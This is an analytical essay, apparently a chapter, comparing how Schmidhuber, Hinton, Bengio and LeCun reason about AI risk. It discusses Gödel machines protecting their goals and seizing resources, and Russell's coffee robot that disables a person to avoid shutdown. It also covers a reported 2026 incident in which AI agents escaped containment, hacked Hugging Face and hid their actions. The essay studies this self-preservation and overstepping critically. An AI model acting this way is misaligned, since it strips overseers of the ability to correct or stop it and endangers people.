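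Even when a proof exists, the search for it can take far too long. The proof searcher tries small programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs a much smaller share of its time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰. Even if that program needed only a millionth of a second to write the right proof, the searcher would take roughly 10¹⁴ seconds, or three million years, to find it. In Schmidhuber's analysis this delay is a constant, because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task, but it makes the search impractical.

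The axioms are another obstacle. Proving that a rewrite will increase reward over a whole lifetime requires assumptions about how the world will respond, and a false assumption can lead to a valid proof of a false conclusion. AI systems that prove difficult theorems could shorten the search for proofs, but they would not supply correct axioms about the world. Some proofs should be easy, such as a proof that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the time it takes to install the change. But the easy proofs will mostly yield modest improvements, not the leap to superintelligence that makes the idea exciting.

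In *New Millennium AI*, Schmidhuber acknowledged that no practical Gödel machine existed. Current work on recursive self-improvement relies mostly on experiments but has a related difficulty. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) quotes Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who was about to join OpenAI, as saying that "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems is verification. An AI that cannot tell whether its latest change was good may stop improving after one round.

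### Improvement toward any goal

The Gödel machine's procedure works the same way whatever its utility function contains. Schmidhuber's survey of the field, *2006* (2007), describes the machine's goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function." The same guarantee would therefore apply to a machine built to spread malaria as to one built to cure it.

*Gödel Machines* describes environments in which a machine gets the most reward by activating its own "pleasure center" as fast as possible, forever. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to save time, and still be completely successful by the theory's standard.

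The paper's examples of good performance also include several of the subgoals that worry Hinton. A robot that gets reward for every hour it keeps running will look for fuel and avoid cliffs. A machine with 100 years to solve a hard problem might spend the first ten building faster hardware out of "the physical resources of its environment." It would get more computation done this way if the new hardware were more than 100/90, or about 1.11, times as fast. People might need those resources too, but the machine would take that into account only if its utility function included their needs.

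A Gödel machine would also protect its goal, because correcting the goal would usually score worse under the old utility function. This is Russell's objection to fixed objectives, applied to a machine that can improve everything else about itself. Goal protection would be useful if the goal were right. The protective instinct that Hinton hopes for would generally survive a Gödel machine's rewrites of itself, though the theory doesn't explain how to specify that instinct.

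### What he said about risk in 2011

Schmidhuber connected this research to risk in an email interview with a blogger. XiXiDu (2011), in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe people out. "Low for the next few months," he replied. But when asked whether an AI could improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days, he called the probability "High for the next few decades," because some of his group's work "seems to be almost there."

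This was an optimistic description of a machine that nobody had built. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, commented under the interview that people who work on general AI may overestimate the chance of achieving it soon because they expect their own approach to succeed. Schmidhuber seems to be a good example. In *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he likewise argued that self-improving AI was further along than many philosophers and futurists knew.

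XiXiDu also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building general AI. Schmidhuber answered with a passage from one of his papers, in which he wrote that all attempts to ensure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed." He argued that once somebody publishes working code for a self-improving AI that accepts any utility function, many users will give it many different goals, some of which will conflict with human goals. He added that physics and the supply of resources will determine which goals help AIs multiply. On which values are good, he wrote that "the survivors will define this in hindsight."

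The first part of this argument comes directly from the Gödel machine, where the utility function is whatever the user enters. A careful user might still build a friendly AI, but that wouldn't stop the next user from entering something else. Bengio, who faces the same problem with Scientist AI, turns to laws and treaties. One reader of the interview concluded that whoever finds such a recipe shouldn't publish it. Secrecy might only gain time, since others could make the same discovery, but that time would be valuable to anyone trying to make AI safe.

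The remark about survivors turns a prediction about which values will spread into something like a standard for judging them. Values that help an AI multiply may well spread, and the surviving AIs may approve of them. But their approval wouldn't show that the values are good, just as praise from a dictator's surviving subjects wouldn't show that he ruled well if he had killed all his critics. People alive today can still judge that a future would be bad, even if everybody living in it disagreed.

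### Can many AIs keep one another in check?

In later interviews, Schmidhuber has described competition among many AIs more optimistically. He thinks AI will become too cheap for a few companies to control. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he predicts that a data center worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten, and that everyone will own AI that improves their lives.

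Such a market offers two reasons for calm. Customers pay for AI that helps them, so commercial pressure should favor helpful systems. And if one AI turns dangerous, many others might be able to stop it.

Commercial pressure does shape AI, but it favors whatever customers will pay for, and some customers want to hurt others. That pressure also depends on people having the money. In the long-run future Schmidhuber describes, AIs have their own goals and run most of the economy, so they would no longer need to please human buyers.

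A balance among AIs is hard to reconcile with Schmidhuber's 2011 interview answer about self-improvement within hours or days. Suppose two AIs improve at the same rate and one starts a week earlier. If their abilities double every year, the leader is about 1 percent ahead and the other can resist it, but if they double every day, the leader is 2⁷ = 128 times as capable. A reader raised this tension in a comment under the interview. Another replied that the world is big and already has large differences in power, and that an AI without physical means might run into practical obstacles.

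Schmidhuber's recent emphasis on hardware makes that reply more plausible. In July 2026 he told Schlak that the real leap will begin when an AI can navigate the physical world as well as a human. Robots that can operate the machines and tools people use now could build more robots, starting a "civilization of machines" that copies and improves itself. He called self-improving hardware "the ultimate form of scaling on the path to superintelligence." He is still working toward this. In September, Sakana AI announced in *The Next Frontier* (2026) that he was joining the Tokyo company as chief scientific advisor and would be involved in its laboratory for recursive self-improvement.

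Factories take longer to build than software takes to copy, so a process that needs new hardware would give rivals more time to respond. But that process would not finish in hours or days, so Schmidhuber can't easily keep both his old forecast of that speed and his confidence in a balance among rivals. One system might also gain a large lead through software before the factories matter, and he says in his September note that software-based self-improvement is already practical.

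Even a lasting balance might not protect people. In the 19th century, the European powers kept one another from dominating Europe while they divided up most of Africa. Rival AIs could similarly restrain one another and still take what they wanted from humans, who would be too weak to take part in the balance.

### Frogs, ants and indifference

Schmidhuber's best-known argument against fearing advanced AIs is that they will care about us as little as we care about ants. He told BCG that most beings are interested mainly in those like themselves, because they can collaborate or compete with them. Politicians, for example, are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He added that all the ants in the world together still weigh about as much as all the people.

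The example shows that a species can survive the indifference of a more powerful one, though any particular ant may not. A builder who pours concrete over a nest has nothing against ants and may not know they are there. Hinton's carbon dioxide example likewise involves no hatred of people.

Ants are also unusually well suited to living alongside a much more powerful species that pays them little attention. They are small, breed quickly and can live in places that people aren't using. Tigers need a lot of land and have lost most of theirs, largely to people who wanted farms and timber. Humans need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, so they would probably fare more like tigers.

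Schmidhuber's partial answer is that AIs will have better places to go. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said that most resources lie outside the "thin biosphere." He is right, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. A machine civilization spread across the solar system would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. But an indifferent machine has no reason to give up even that, and the first machines would have to start here, using the Earth's metals and energy to build whatever took them into space.

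He also draws an argument from his work on curiosity. In quotations that organism.earth collects, he says that AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilization. That interest would give them a reason to keep people around, but it fits badly with the claim that they will ignore us as we ignore ants.

His formula for curiosity makes the protection look temporary. A subject brings reward only while the observer is still learning to compress it. If learning about human history saved an AI 60 bits at first, later study might save 20 and then 2, until the AI understood us as well as it ever would. Studying people would then bring it no more reward than staying in the dark room. Even before that, curiosity would not necessarily make an AI kind. Scientists harm laboratory mice in order to learn about them, and an AI could learn a great deal about humans through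 experiments that no human would agree to.

### Welcoming the successors

When Deutsche Telekom asked Schmidhuber about people who fear that robots will be better than us, he said he had been trying since the 1980s to build something capable of replacing him, and that he considered this "the natural next step for mankind." He expected machines much cleverer than people in every important respect to spread through the Milky Way, which he said humans could never do. He found this wonderful and said "that's why I'm not worried at all."

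TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, a report on one of Schmidhuber's keynote speeches, quotes him making the same point more bluntly: "We are not going to stay the crown of creation, that's clear." He said people could still find beauty in being part of a process comparable to the origin of life, in which the universe takes its next step toward complexity.

Hinton and Bengio could accept much of the forecast behind these remarks. Schmidhuber agrees with them that machines will far exceed human intelligence, that they will pursue subgoals such as survival and more resources, and that nobody can guarantee that all of them will have friendly goals. His dates are not far from theirs either. In the *New Millennium AI* paper, he argued that each major breakthrough in computing had come roughly twice as fast as the one before, with the invention of the World Wide Web in 1990 as the latest. If the next interval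 is 25 years and each later one is half as long, the series ends in

1990 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 2040

Schmidhuber expected that between 2030 and 2040, individual machines would approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined. His method depends heavily on which events count as major breakthroughs, and he wondered whether history only seems to speed up because people remember recent events in more detail. Still, his dates fall within Bengio's range of 2028 to 2043.

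Schmidhuber disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, who are both worried about AI, over what competition will lead to and whether it matters that humans lose. He and Hinton both expect competition to favor the AIs that multiply fastest. This alarms Hinton, but Schmidhuber treats it as the process that will determine future values.

Greater complexity is not obviously good in itself, since a galaxy full of elaborate machines that felt nothing might be no better than an empty one. Schmidhuber's research gives him a possible reply, because he regards consciousness as a by-product of compression. In his view, a machine that compresses its history will form an internal symbol for itself, since it is involved in everything it observes, and he is willing to call the machine conscious whenever that symbol is active. If he is right, machine successors would have inner lives. That would make their existence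 more valuable, but it would not make up for what happened to the people they replaced, just as the birth of one child does not make up for the death of another.

Schmidhuber passes the reasoning test most clearly on methods and control. He uses his work on self-improvement and world models to argue for what kind of machine will become superintelligent, and he concludes that nobody can keep every AI friendly because a Gödel machine can be given any utility function. He passes only partly on timing. His 2011 forecast relied on his group's own progress, but his other dates come from the falling price of computing and a pattern he saw in history. He fails on whether succession would be bad. The Gödel machine accepts any goal, and compression progress measures how interesting something is to an observer, so neither gives him a reason to prefer a universe that belongs to machines.

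## Did the research programs come before the risk views?

Schmidhuber's hopes for machine successors may be older than his research. He has wanted to build an AI smarter than himself since he was 15, years before his 1987 thesis, and that wish probably led to his research program. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, by contrast, each worked on neural networks for decades before saying much in public about existential risk.

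### What they said before 2023

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation at a London conference between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the risk. Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, interviewed Hinton, Bengio and LeCun separately. With Schmidhuber's 2011 interview and an online debate from 2019, the record looks like this:

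| Year | Researcher | When advanced AI might arrive | On existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Schmidhuber | Rapid self-improvement likely within "the next few decades" | Attempts to keep every AI friendly "seem doomed" |
| 2015 | Hinton | "No sooner than 2070" | Doubts that people could control it |
| 2018 | Hinton | 10 to 100 years until AI can pass for human in a two-hour conversation | Nuclear war and engineered viruses are much bigger threats |
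| 2018 | Bengio | Decades to centuries, as he later recalled | "Science fiction" |
| 2018 | LeCun | Perhaps 50 years, perhaps 100 | Nobody should worry about a robot takeover |
| 2019 | LeCun | Nobody has a design for it yet | Someone would have to build such a threat on purpose |

In Ford's 2018 book, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all expected human-level AI to take a long time and thought people should worry about other things first. Their research programs already differed, but no one could have predicted from those differences alone which two would warn about AI risk five years later.

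Hinton was less calm than his 2018 answer suggests. At the 2015 conference, Bostrom complained that people either thought controlling AI was hopeless or assumed the problem would solve itself. "I am in the camp that is hopeless," Hinton told him later that day, explaining that political systems would use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." The reporter asked whether anyone could control an AI, and Hinton compared it to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring." The example behind his 2025 proposal for maternal instincts therefore dates from 2015 or earlier.

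In 2023, he used the same word in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, saying that if AI systems want control, "it will be hopeless." His opinion about control had hardly changed, but his timeline had shortened from at least 55 years to between five and 20. Although he already held this view of control, he told The Spectator that until very recently the risks had looked "a long way off," and he described himself on a New Yorker podcast as "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks."

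Hinton also had most of the premises of his 2023 argument by 2018. He told Ford that people can't pass on their connection strengths, and that very advanced AI would require communities of systems, because a community can see more data than any one member. But he expected those systems to learn from one another roughly as people do, through training experiences that others had prepared. In that interview, at least, he did not draw the contrast between people and digital copies that later alarmed him.

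Bengio initially based his calm about runaway self-improvement on his research. He told Ford that stories about it were "not compatible with how we build AI right now," and that they distracted people from killer robots, biased data and political manipulation. He now thinks the danger comes from the way developers build AI. Both arguments start from current methods, but they reach opposite conclusions about risk.

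LeCun was as relaxed about AI risk in 2018 as he is today, but his reasons for expecting people to control AI were partly different. He told Ford that people learn much of their value system, and that developers would train machines to behave well as parents educate children. The design he proposed four years later hard-wired the agent's basic drives so that they could not change. He also rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff because every physical process eventually runs into limits, an argument that does not depend on neural networks.

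LeCun was interested in world models before he made any of these statements, so in a broad sense his research program came before his view on risk. But he was already confident that AI could be controlled before he published the design he now gives as his reason. The guardrail argument therefore looks at least partly like support he worked out later for a view he already held.

### The coffee robot

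In September 2019, LeCun and Zador published their essay on dominance, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in *Scientific American*. In the worst case they imagined, armies of superintelligent robots fight a world war but "remain under our command." LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and Russell and Bengio joined the debate in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

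Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and *p* is the chance that the person switches the robot off, its expected reward is

- 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone
- 1 if it presses the button

The robot presses the button however small *p* is, and it needs no hatred or desire for power to do so.

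Zador objected that attacking people is risky for a robot, because they may retaliate. If they stop the robot with probability *q*, pressing the button is worth 1 − *q*, and the robot should press it only if *q* is smaller than *p*. LeCun wanted a safeguard in the objective. With a penalty *h* for harming anyone, pressing the button is worth 1 − *h*. If *p* is 0.001, a penalty of 0.01 is enough to keep the robot from pressing it.

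So the safeguard can be small, but it has to cover every option people would object to. Zador himself remarked that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. The force field injures nobody, so the penalty doesn't apply and the plan is worth the full 1 again. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he is trying to avoid.

LeCun also argued that people can correct an objective when it causes trouble. Facebook, where he then worked, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in its app as an objective. Russell accepted these facts but thought they supported his own side, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and was fortunate that it could still change it.

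Bengio, acting as mediator, suggested that a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem might satisfy LeCun and Zador but did not satisfy Russell. A remaining 0.1 percent risk to nearly eight billion people comes to almost eight million expected deaths, so Russell had reason to demand more certainty. Bengio also worried that one stupid or greedy person could release a dangerous AI, and that there would be less time to correct mistakes as systems became more powerful. He had accepted much of the case for alarm by 2019, but he also wrote that such machines were "not for tomorrow."

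### What the three agreed on

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun agreed on what AI still lacked. They co-wrote two overviews of deep learning, one for *Nature* in 2015 and one for the Association for Computing Machinery in 2021, after their Turing Award. In 2015 they expected learning without human labels to become far more important, and they thought major progress would come from systems that combined learned representations with complex reasoning.

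By 2021 they had seen that bigger networks often perform much better, but they wrote that scale alone would not overcome certain weaknesses. Networks needed too many examples, did badly in unfamiliar conditions and were poor at deliberate reasoning. All three wanted neural networks to learn to reason without hand-written symbolic rules. Both overviews were about methods rather than danger. They show that less than two years before ChatGPT, the three men agreed on much of what neural networks lacked and on the claim that scale alone would not supply it, which Bengio soon came to doubt and LeCun still defends.

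When Hinton and Bengio warned publicly about AI risk in 2023, Hinton had been working on his research program for about 50 years and Bengio for 37. A decades-long program can't by itself explain why a researcher changed his mind within a few months. Both men had recently added to their programs, Hinton with mortal computation and Bengio with GFlowNets, and those additions probably contributed to the change, but both say that language models prompted it.

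### Why language models moved two of the four

A research program might instead affect how much a researcher learns from new evidence. Probability theory makes this idea precise. To update a belief that human-level AI is close, a person multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true:

new odds = old odds × *P*(evidence | AI is close) / *P*(evidence | AI is not close)

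Suppose two researchers each put the chance that human-level AI is close at 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then see GPT-4. One believes that reasoning is the main thing missing, so he thinks such a system is eight times as likely if human-level AI is close as if it is not. His odds rise to 8 to 9, or 47 percent. The other believes that the missing piece is learning how the physical world works, so he thinks a fluent chatbot is only 1.2 times as likely, and his estimate rises to 12 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people can reason correctly from the same chatbot and reach very different estimates.

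| Researcher | What he thought AI lacked | What he made of language models | Effect on his view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Reasoning, which he expected to come late | Digital networks may learn better than brains | Much shorter timeline, public alarm |
| Bengio | System 2 reasoning | Scale was closing the gap | Much shorter timeline, public alarm |
| LeCun | Knowledge of the world gained by observation | Good with text, still without that knowledge | No new worry |
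| Schmidhuber | A controller that plans with a world model, and capable robot bodies | Useful as a part, not enough alone | No new worry |

Bengio fits the hypothesis best, because he had published his opinion of what was missing before he saw GPT-4. Hinton fits it less well. He had told Ford it would be "quite a long time" before large networks could reason as well as people, so he had reason to be surprised by PaLM's grasp of jokes. But he explains his change of mind mainly by the advantages of copying, which he had known about for years.

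LeCun told Ford that the main obstacle was getting machines to learn how the world works by watching it. The chatbots of 2023 did not remove that obstacle, so his calm that year was consistent with what he had told Ford. His later calm is harder to explain this way. In 2024 he also named reasoning and mathematics as weaknesses of language models, but he did not start to worry when AI systems became good at both.

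The chatbots roughly fit the schedule Schmidhuber already had in mind. Even if they had come much sooner than he expected, he might not have been frightened, because shorter timelines are bad news only to people who fear what advanced AI will bring.

The hypothesis is easy to abuse because one can make almost any reaction fit a researcher's earlier work after the fact. It is most convincing when the researcher said beforehand what he was waiting for, as Bengio and LeCun did.

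### How they explain one another

On 22 June 2023, three months after the release of GPT-4, Bengio and LeCun debated in Toronto whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The physicist Max Tegmark joined Bengio in arguing that it does, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell joined LeCun in arguing that it does not. The event was a public Munk Debate, and the audience voted before and after. At the start, 67 percent agreed with Bengio's side and 33 percent with LeCun's, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The organizer, Munk Debates (2023), reported that only 3 percent had changed their opinions by the end, and that the shift was toward LeCun's side.

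That result is very weak evidence of who argued better. If the 3 percent is a net shift, it could have come from about 9 percent of each camp switching sides for no particular reason. Bengio's camp was larger, so it would have lost 6 percent of the audience while LeCun's lost 3 percent. Bengio's side had a clear majority both before and after the debate.

LeCun thinks technical mistakes are part of the reason people worry. In late 2023, as VentureBeat reported, he wrote that some technology leaders were genuinely afraid, but wrongly assumed that superhuman AI was near and would have "all the characteristics of current LLMs." He also accused them of a superiority complex. His technical explanation may well fit people frightened by chatbots, but it doesn't explain Hinton's doubts about control, which Hinton expressed in 2015, before LLMs existed.

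According to a video script by the blogger jai, LeCun also called it a "simple fact" that people who are terrified of human-level AI rarely build AI models. Hinton and Bengio are obvious exceptions.

Bengio looks for psychological causes. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that people dismiss the thought that their work could be hugely destructive because they want to believe it does good, and he admitted that he had ignored the danger himself. This could explain why many AI researchers stay calm, but all four pioneers had reason to want to believe their work does good, so it can't explain why only two of them changed their minds.

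He also offered a comparison from machine learning, where several models can fit the same data equally well but make very different predictions about situations the data do not cover. Nobody has experience of machines smarter than people, so researchers who agree about today's systems can reach very different conclusions about future ones, roughly as the three men did after 2021.

Bengio thought they also meant different things by caution. He cited the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 considered whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi gave it a 10 percent chance and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and prepare. Bengio sided with Fermi about what scientists should claim and with Szilard about what governments and companies should do. In the same essay, he criticized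 people who ridicule others' fears as science fiction, a phrase he had used to Ford five years earlier.

### The Hugging Face hack

When OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hinton saw deception and dangerous subgoals, while LeCun saw obedient agents in badly built containment. These two descriptions of what the agents did are compatible. An agent that hides its actions because discovery might end its task is still working on the task, but it has also adopted a subgoal nobody wanted. Russell's coffee robot would likewise be doing what its owner asked.

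The two men differ over the remedy. If LeCun is right, competent engineers should be able to stop the next incident with better containment. On 25 September, according to Ma, OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. This is evidence against easy containment, but it isn't conclusive, because LeCun could say that the new safeguards were bad too. Constantin reported that he believes many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

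But this reply weakens the argument LeCun made to Russell in 2019, which assumed that builders would be careful. He said then that it would take "a fantasy world" for people to be smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. By his own account, companies that build some of the world's most capable agents now contain them badly, though those agents are not superintelligent and the companies may learn from their mistakes.

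He also told Russell that nobody had a good design for a machine that could find new strategies for reaching its objective in the real world. OpenAI's agents did something very similar, and he still was not worried. Their behavior should have mattered to him if his research program determined which evidence he took seriously.

His reading of the hack doesn't depend on his research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, reached a similar one. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Hinton's reading doesn't depend on anything he discovered about learning either, because he was applying the argument about subgoals that Russell had put to LeCun seven years earlier. The programs explain the four men's reactions to language models better than they explain this disagreement.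 GPT-4 raised the question of how close machines had come to human intelligence, and each man's research had given him a way to judge that. The hack raised the question of whether people can control machines that pursue a goal, which LeCun had answered before the agents existed.

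## Does having been right against the majority encourage dissent?

For much of their careers, colleagues told all four researchers that neural networks would never amount to much, and the colleagues were wrong. That experience might have made the four more confident in what they already believed, or more willing to oppose the majority again, whether by warning of extinction or by dismissing such warnings. It can't explain which side each of them takes, because all four had the experience and they disagree.

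### The years of rejection

Hinton's doctoral adviser in Edinburgh gave up on neural networks at about the time Hinton arrived. Hinton told Mitchell that his adviser then spent five years urging him to give them up too. LeCun found in about 1980 that hardly anyone outside Japan still published on neural networks. He told Mitchell that his own adviser didn't work on them either, but agreed to sign the papers because LeCun looked smart enough.

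In the 1990s, banks used LeCun's networks to read checks, but other researchers were moving to methods with a tidier mathematical theory. Neural networks became "the topic of mockery." LeCun stopped working on them in 1996, when the breakup of AT&T separated his group from the engineers who sold the check readers. He then worked on compressing scanned documents until 2002. When he, Hinton and Bengio later tried to revive the field, they depended on a program that Hinton had started with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. In 2007, the organizers of NIPS, a leading conference, rejected their workshop proposal, so the three used the Canadian money to hold a "pirate workshop," and hundreds of people came.

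In 2011, LeCun submitted a paper to a computer vision conference about a network that labeled every pixel in a picture. It matched or beat the best existing results and ran 50 times faster than its closest rival. All three reviewers were very negative, and he recalls comments asking why the network should learn features that people could build in by hand. The next year, Hinton and two students won the ImageNet object recognition contest by a wide margin. Communications of the ACM dates the field's mainstream acceptance to that win. By 2014, LeCun says, the same conference was rejecting papers that did not use neural networks. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

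Schmidhuber told The Nomad Magazine that he has predicted since the 1970s that smarter-than-human AI could arrive in his lifetime, while many fellow computer scientists expected it to take far longer, "perhaps even millennia." Many of them have since changed their minds.

The pioneers were right that neural networks would work but wrong about some important details. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun believed that deep networks would need a stage of training without labels before backpropagation could work, and LeCun told Mitchell that this turned out to be unnecessary. In the 1980s, Hinton and his colleague Terry Sejnowski were so sure that the brain learns the way Boltzmann machines do that they agreed to share the Nobel Prize in medicine if only one of them won it. The pioneers' record supports trusting them on whether a method has a future more than on narrower questions, such as whether a guardrail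 will hold.

### What Hinton and LeCun took from it

In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded during Nobel week in December 2024, Hinton says that researchers in an unpopular field have to be confident they are right when everyone else says they are wrong. He learned this early. His atheist parents sent him to a Christian school at seven, and he thought everybody around him believed "obvious nonsense." At about nine, he heard his father discuss continental drift on the radio, a theory that most geologists then rejected but later had to accept.

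Hinton advises young researchers to keep an unpopular idea until they have worked out why it is wrong. He adds that most such ideas are wrong, and that he is "very good at ignoring what other people say." The advice includes a point at which to give up the idea, and Hinton reached one himself in 2023, when he abandoned his long-held belief that brains were better than digital networks.

LeCun's lesson is about how other people change their minds. He told Mitchell that it is surprisingly hard to "snap people out of a particular way of thinking," because they dismiss evidence until it becomes incontrovertible and then all change their minds at once. He thinks research communities get stuck in "very deep local minima," a term for low points where training can stall even though a better solution exists elsewhere. He immediately gave language models as a current example. According to French Tech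 Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said at the VivaTech fair that people who expect these models to lead to superintelligence "took the pill, and now they're hypnotized."

This lesson explains how a majority can ignore good evidence, but it doesn't show that today's majority is doing so. A single researcher can get stuck in a local minimum too. LeCun's complaint about the 1990s also counts partly against him. He calls it "completely wrong methodologically" to dismiss a method that works better because one's theory doesn't apply to it. Language models now work better than anything else on a great many tasks, and some of his objections to them have been theoretical. He can answer that they still don't work for the things he cares about, such as household robots. That reply is fair for robots but not for mathematics, where he wrongly expected language models to do badly.

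### Were they readier to dissent after 2012?

The four pioneers were unusually independent before anyone knew they were right, so success can't have created their willingness to dissent. Hinton resisted his adviser in the 1970s. When Nicholas Thompson asked whether he had ever considered giving up, Hinton said he "never doubted" that something could learn connection strengths as the brain does (transcript on VoiceTube). People tend to remember their past confidence as steadier than it was, but he did stay in the field. LeCun says in Intel's *The Oral History of AI* that others sometimes saw people like him as "marginal crazy people," and that he relied on "a sort of heuristic belief" in neural networks. A researcher who cared a lot about majority opinion would probably have left the field before 2012.

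Hinton and Bengio also did not start dissenting about AI risk once they had won. They waited 11 years after ImageNet, and in 2018, when the scientific argument was largely over, both still told Ford that other problems were more pressing. Hinton's Nobel Prize came 17 months after his public warning, so it can't have prompted him to speak, though it may have enlarged his audience. Hinton prides himself on ignoring others, but for decades he thought about this risk much as most people did. When the Nobel interviewer asked what he would have done differently, he said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner, and explained that most people don't think about that problem until it gets close.

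The hypothesis fits LeCun better, at least on research methods. He left AT&T in 2002 to return to neural networks after his employer's interests had changed. By 2025 he was "the odd man out at Meta," according to The Wall Street Journal's *He's Been Right About AI for 40 Years* (2025). Meta was spending heavily on language models, and a 28-year-old executive hired that summer had become his boss. LeCun explained why he left Meta in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, Heikkilä's January 2026 interview for the *Financial Times*. He said Mark Zuckerberg liked his work on world models, but the people Meta had hired to build superintelligence were "completely LLM-pilled." Some of them would have preferred him not to call language models a dead end in public. "I'm not gonna change my mind because some dude thinks I'm wrong," he said. "I'm not wrong."

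### The majority moved

Whether an opinion counts as dissent depends on what other people think, and that has changed a great deal.

| Researcher | Whom he opposed before 2012 | Whom he opposes now | How opinion has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio | AI researchers who thought neural networks were a dead end | People who consider the danger of losing control remote or easy to manage | Toward them since early 2023 |
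| LeCun | Researchers who preferred hand-built features or tidier theories | Companies relying on language models, and people who fear an AI takeover | Partly toward him on methods, away from him on risk |
| Schmidhuber | Colleagues who expected smarter-than-human AI to take centuries or more | People who want humans to stay in charge | Toward him on timing |

In early 2023, few senior neural network researchers warned of human extinction. By autumn 2026, leaders of major AI laboratories were calling for a slowdown. Hundreds of scientists also signed the October letter on containment with Hinton and Bengio, although the letter was not about extinction. If the two men mainly enjoyed opposing the majority, this growing agreement should have made their cause less attractive to them, but neither has softened his warnings.

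LeCun became a dissenter on risk without changing his mind. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes him telling *The New York Times* that he had "never believed" either that AI systems were intrinsically dangerous or that giving everyone access to them was a mistake. When he told Ford in 2018 not to worry about a robot takeover, Hinton and Bengio were saying much the same. He need not have become more willing to dissent to keep saying it.

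LeCun is also less alone on methods than his reputation suggests. Marcus, the cognitive scientist who disputes Hinton's view of language models, has criticized them for even longer than LeCun has. In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus objects that LeCun has been inconsistent about language models and that many others share his current criticisms. Ojha, in *The Man Who Can't Be Moved*, cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the two students behind the ImageNet win, who said on a podcast that larger models alone would not be enough and that something crucial was missing. Ojha also cites the researcher Noam Brown, who thought most researchers expected human-level AI to need further breakthroughs, probably within five to 20 years. Many people who agree that breakthroughs are needed still fear AI, so LeCun's view of methods has more support than his view of risk.

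### Schmidhuber and the question of credit

Schmidhuber's experience of success was different because he thinks others received much of the credit. In The Nomad Magazine, he says that in 1990 he published the principle of two competing networks, which is now used to generate many images and deepfakes. He traces the transformer's principles to a network he built in 1991, and Long Short-Term Memory to a thesis that his student Sepp Hochreiter wrote that year. He says "pretty much all the current buzzwords" date from that time.

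Schmidhuber is just as keen to correct the record for others. He credits Julius Lilienfeld with the principle of the modern transistor in 1925, two decades before Bell Laboratories, and traces deep networks to Leibniz's chain rule of 1676. Hinton told Ford that "lots of different people" had invented versions of backpropagation. Disputes like these are partly about what counts as inventing something. One person may publish a principle long before another makes it work on a large scale, and it isn't obvious how to divide the credit.

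Resentment probably didn't push Schmidhuber to take the opposite side on AI risk from the three Turing Award winners. They don't share a side, so he couldn't have opposed them all, and he gave his main arguments about risk in 2011, seven years before the award.

The dispute may have affected Schmidhuber's confidence instead. If he believes that nearly every important idea in current AI came from his laboratory around 1990, he has reason to expect his other ideas from that period, such as artificial curiosity and self-improving machines, to succeed. That could make him surer about how superintelligence will arise. It wouldn't give him a reason to welcome machine successors, which he had hoped to build since he was a teenager.

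### Does success make people overconfident?

Researchers have looked for this effect mainly among financial forecasters, whose predictions are frequent and easy to check. In *The Dynamics of Overconfidence*, Deaves, Lüders and Schröder (2005) used a monthly survey of about 350 German market professionals. Each gave a range they were 90 percent sure would contain the DAX stock index six months later. The researchers converted these ranges into one-month forecasts and checked nearly 5,000 month-to-month changes.

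Many of the forecasters were right only 40 to 70 percent of the time. After a correct forecast, they typically became more certain, narrowing their next range by about 4 percent of the average width, and after a wrong one they widened it by about the same amount. But recent results explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how their ranges changed. For every three extra years of experience, the share of correct ranges was about 1.2 percentage points lower. Deaves and his co-authors traced this to more experienced people forecasting worse, not to greater certainty.

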